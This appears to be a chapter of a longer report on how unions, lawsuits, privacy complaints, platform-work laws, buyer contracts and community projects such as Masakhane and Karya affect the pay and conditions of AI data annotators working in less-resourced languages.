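A team that saves money by having a model write its prompts could pass the savings on to its annotators, but it doesn't have to. Pressure for better pay and conditions comes from workers' organisations, courts, regulators, some buyers of labels, and community projects that set their own terms. Most of this pressure began with content moderators or with freelancers on large platforms, so it reaches annotators of less-resourced languages unevenly.

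### Workers' organisations

In May 2023 more than 150 people who did content work for Meta, ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and OpenAI founded the African Content Moderators Union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* calls it the continent's first union of content moderators. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, had earlier lost his job at Sama soon after he tried to form a union there. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

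The Data Labelers Association, also Kenyan, represents people who train AI systems. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists its aims as better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job posing as an AI sex chatbot. The association was still signing up members at a large event in Nairobi in February 2026.

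In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers choose research questions about their own workplaces, study them with their colleagues and publish the results as reports, films or comics. Nineteen people in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have taken part. Some of their subjects directly affect the quality of data. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student and annotator, made a film about how poorly data workers in Syria are trained. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former moderator, designed a mental health programme for data workers. Insiders can document problems that confidentiality agreements hide from other researchers, although colleagues with complaints may be the most willing to help them.

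How much a union can win depends partly on the language. If annotators in Nairobi demand $10 an hour instead of $5 for labelling English text, the vendor can send the work to Manila. It can't do that with Luo, because most people who read Luo live around Lake Victoria. That should strengthen Luo annotators' position, but if the language brings in little revenue, the buyer can credibly threaten to go without the data.

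Higher pay alone might not make existing annotators more accurate, since the surprise raise in Herbst's experiment had no measurable effect. Better training could have a more direct effect, as could looser confidentiality rules that let annotators ask another speaker about a phrase they don't recognise.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, the suit seeks compensation, protection for unions, an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office, and for outsourced moderators to have the same pay scale and health care as Meta's employees. Meta replies that it never employed Motaung. His lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their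 screen time.

If the court accepts that argument, clients will find it harder to leave pay and care to a vendor, as OpenAI did. But the case has moved slowly. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court decided in February 2023 that it could hear the claim against Meta, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024. In February 2026 the employment court postponed another ruling, which delayed any trial.

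A group of moderators brought a second case in March 2023, when Sama was closing its moderation hub. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) puts the original group at 43, and it later grew to 185. The court ordered the companies to keep paying salaries and to halt the redundancies until it had decided the case. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* accuses Sama and Meta of ignoring those orders. In another suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

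Even if the moderators win, they may struggle to collect the money from Sama, which is closing and liquidating its assets. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab complains that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits from their labour. Whether the moderators are paid may depend largely on whether the judges hold Meta responsible.

A third dispute concerns victims of hate speech. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead in 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. Meareg, along with another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, alleges that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) wrote in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court would hear Meta's objections on 12 November to new evidence.

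This case could do more for safety data than the other two, although it is not about working conditions. A company that has to compensate victims of hateful posts in Amharic has a financial reason to buy Amharic labels.

However, the High Court took the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. A cautious company might conclude that hiring moderators in a country makes it easier for people to sue the company there. Courts could avoid discouraging local hiring by basing jurisdiction on where users live.

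### Privacy complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law (GDPR). In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of making people undergo biometric checks to earn money. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Outlier's pages contained trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and contributors had to verify their faces repeatedly. Scale AI also allegedly ignored contributors' requests for their own data. The complaints went to authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, none of which had ruled when Rijo wrote. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead.

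Scale AI rejects the allegations. It says that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and keeps payments accurate (*The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, Popular AI, 2026). According to Scale AI's notice of August 2026, software on some projects captures the contributor's screen about once a minute, or roughly 300 times in a five-hour session. Contributors can refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. If the software detects a breach, they can lose their account or their pay, in severe cases because of a single image.

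The complaints could affect pay as well as privacy, because a full record of their activity would let annotators work out how much of their time went unpaid. The effect on labels is less certain. Identity checks make it harder to rent out an account, so a ruling that restricted these checks might leave developers less sure who was labelling their data. Monitoring can also catch people who copy answers from a chatbot, but frequent screenshots may make honest annotators reluctant to look up a slang term in another window.

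The GDPR would help an Igbo speaker who works for Outlier in Italy, but it would help a Telugu speaker in Hyderabad only if Scale AI changed its practices worldwide.

### Laws on platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than privacy law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This could give some freelancers a right to the minimum wage in countries that have one. A human also has to make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform has to explain it. This could improve the labels too, because workers have less reason to be careful when they can be suspended without explanation.

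The directive applies to work done in the EU, even for a platform based elsewhere. It could therefore help many annotators who work in smaller European languages such as Latvian and Maltese, but few who work in Hausa or Quechua.

Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a broader agreement, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists pay, health and safety, social security, management by algorithm and employment status among the convention's subjects. The convention covers platform workers whether or not they are legally employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the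 Platform Economy Convention 2026* specifically mentions data work.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind any country before mid-2027. It could cover far more annotators of less-resourced languages than EU law does if India, Kenya and Nigeria ratified and enforced it.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who could benefit directly |
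|---|---|---|
| Motaung's case | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 | Sama's current and former staff |
| Complaints against Scale AI | With regulators since October 2026 | Outlier contributors in the EU |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | People doing platform work in the EU |
| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted in June 2026 | Platform workers in countries that ratify it |

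Laws on platforms would not have changed much for the people who labelled text for OpenAI, because they were already Sama's employees. Unpaid volunteers on university projects would also gain little.

### What buyers could require

A company that buys labels can set conditions without waiting for a court. One way to compare vendors is by their ratings from Fairwork, which awards up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama still scored poorly after making many changes and promises, so a rating can prompt improvements without showing that a workplace is good. Ratings also have little effect if clients choose vendors on price.

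Inspections can overlook the risk of losing a client altogether. Vota (2026) criticises the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, for this in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*.

Buyers could write more specific contracts that set a minimum for take-home pay, let them see a sample of payslips, and count training and meetings as paid time. They could also limit the number of toxic passages per shift and pay for counselling during working hours. Annotators would need a way to report breaches directly to the buyer, since the vendor has little reason to pass complaints on.

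Such clauses cost little compared with the rest of a project. If a dataset of 2,000 prompts costs $30,000, including 700 hours of annotation at $7.50 an hour, doubling the hourly rate would add $5,250, or about 18 per cent. A large company could easily absorb the increase, but a university with a fixed grant might have to drop a few hundred prompts.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing the task on a small scale first, and giving annotators clear instructions and someone to contact. Apart from the wage, any project should follow this advice for the sake of its labels. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, clear rules improved accuracy much more than a bonus did.

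Journals and conferences could also require dataset papers to report how much annotators were paid. Tonneau and colleagues already did so, as did the SEA-SafeguardBench team, but the AfriGuard paper gives no amount. A useful disclosure would include the hourly rate in each country, the typical time per item, any unpaid training and the support offered. If enough papers reported this, researchers could compare how well annotators agree at different rates of pay, although differences in language and task would still complicate the comparison.

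Publishing pay rates could disadvantage teams that rely on volunteers. Such a team would have to report a rate of zero, and reviewers might penalise it more than a wealthy team that paid poorly. Reviewers would need to distinguish volunteers who chose the project and share in its results from people who worked unpaid for someone else's paper.

### Community-run projects

Masakhane, a research community started in 2019 to work on African languages, lets speakers take part in the research. Members collect text, train models and judge the results in their own languages, and contributors can become co-authors. In 2020 the community published machine translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and speakers evaluated the translations for about a third of those languages. Many participants had no formal training in the field.

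This approach finds speakers whom commercial platforms don't reach and lets them decide what is worth collecting, which a higher wage can't do. A community that includes people from Marram is more likely to put "ladder-borrower" on its list of insults. But much of Masakhane's early work was voluntary, and Ousidhoum and colleagues found that many contributors to such projects had gone without proper credit. Reading thousands of hateful posts also demands more of a volunteer than checking translations.

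Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays people in India, many of them in rural areas, to record and label data in Indian languages. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and also gave workers the proceeds when it resold their data. The hourly rate is high for a village but lower than the maximum of $7.50 that Outlier advertises for Telugu work. Outlier recruits graduates for that work, so Karya's achievement is partly that it employs people whom Outlier would probably not hire.

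By then Karya had paid nearly $800,000 to about 30,000 people, an average of about $27 each. That is little more than five hours' work at the minimum rate. Karya intends the work to supplement other income, but without steady demand even a good hourly rate adds little.

Some evidence suggests that people outside the usual pool can produce good data. In 2020 Basil Abraham and colleagues, who included two of Karya's founders, had 36 people record 109 hours of speech in Marathi. Recordings by low-income rural and urban participants were similar in quality to those by university students. However, recordings of sentences read aloud are much easier to check than judgements about hate speech, and the study did not test whether higher pay affected quality.

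Resale could raise pay. If the team that made the 2,000 prompts sold copies to three more buyers for $5,250 each and gave the annotators all the proceeds, their pay would rise from $7.50 to $30 an hour. But nobody will buy a dataset that is free to download, so the team couldn't also release it for free, and free datasets are what small research teams need most. Selling test prompts to many developers also makes it more likely that some of the prompts will end up in training data.

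A standing panel might suit safety data better, because insults change and the data needs regular updates. Twelve speakers each working ten hours a week at $15 an hour would cost $93,600 a year in wages, which ten developers could share for less than $10,000 each. The panel could write new prompts, check translations and settle disputed labels, and its members would lose less time to unpaid training and waiting. Each developer would prefer the others to pay, so a public funder or a regulator would probably have to organise it.

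### Would stricter rules drive the work away?

Vendors may respond to stricter rules by closing, moving the work to another country or replacing annotators with software. Kenya's government has reason to worry about losing these jobs. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs, and Otieno and colleagues report that the dispute between Sama and its moderators reached the president.

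Sama's history partly supports the objection. After Sama left content moderation in March 2023, Meta used another vendor, Majorel, for the work. The dismissed moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. The work also spread to Ghana. In April 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Majorel employed about 150 moderators in Accra, the capital, where lawyers were preparing new claims over the moderators' mental health.

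Sama continued to label data for Meta, including footage from its smart glasses. In February 2026 some of its workers told Swedish newspapers that they had seen users having sex and using the toilet. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that less than two months later Meta ended the contract and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* adds that most of them worked on that contract. In November Sama told its creditors that it was closing, and Perrigo reported that it blamed lawsuits.

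The lawsuits may well have drained Sama's money and put off clients. But the company had also just lost a major contract, after a dispute about users' privacy, not a new labour law. Creditors are more likely to accept lawsuits than poor management as an explanation for the closure. The closure shows that a vendor in legal trouble can fail and that its employees suffer much of the harm, but it doesn't show that higher standards would have ruined Sama.

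Vendors can also leave countries where the rules are weak. Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024, as Mophat Okinyi, the former Sama employee, describes in his study for the Data Workers' Inquiry. At the time, Kenya had not passed the law that he and his colleagues had asked for in their 2023 petition.

Longer notice would protect workers from sudden departures without making annotation much more expensive. Agents on the OpenAI contract took home $240 a month. At that rate, three months' pay for all 1,108 employees would have come to about $800,000, excluding tax. A client could guarantee such a sum in its contract, so that payment would not depend on the vendor staying in business.

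The threat to move work elsewhere also depends on the language. English labelling can go almost anywhere, and Swahili labelling can move from Kenya to Tanzania. Telugu labelling will probably stay in India, because hiring speakers elsewhere would usually cost more. For most less-resourced languages, the greater danger is that the developer will switch to machine-written data or drop the language.

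Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, made another argument against much higher wages, saying they would "distort local labor markets", presumably by drawing people away from other jobs. A company with more than a thousand employees in one city could conceivably have that effect, but paying a dozen Quechua speakers more to label prompts for a few weeks is unlikely to.

Stricter labour rules would be less risky for these languages if developers also had to provide the data. A regulator could require any company that offers a chatbot in Hausa to publish safety results for Hausa, based on prompts that native speakers have checked. The company would then have to pay Hausa annotators or withdraw the service from Hausa speakers. Companies might still withdraw from very small markets, so public money would probably have to cover part of the cost for the smallest languages.
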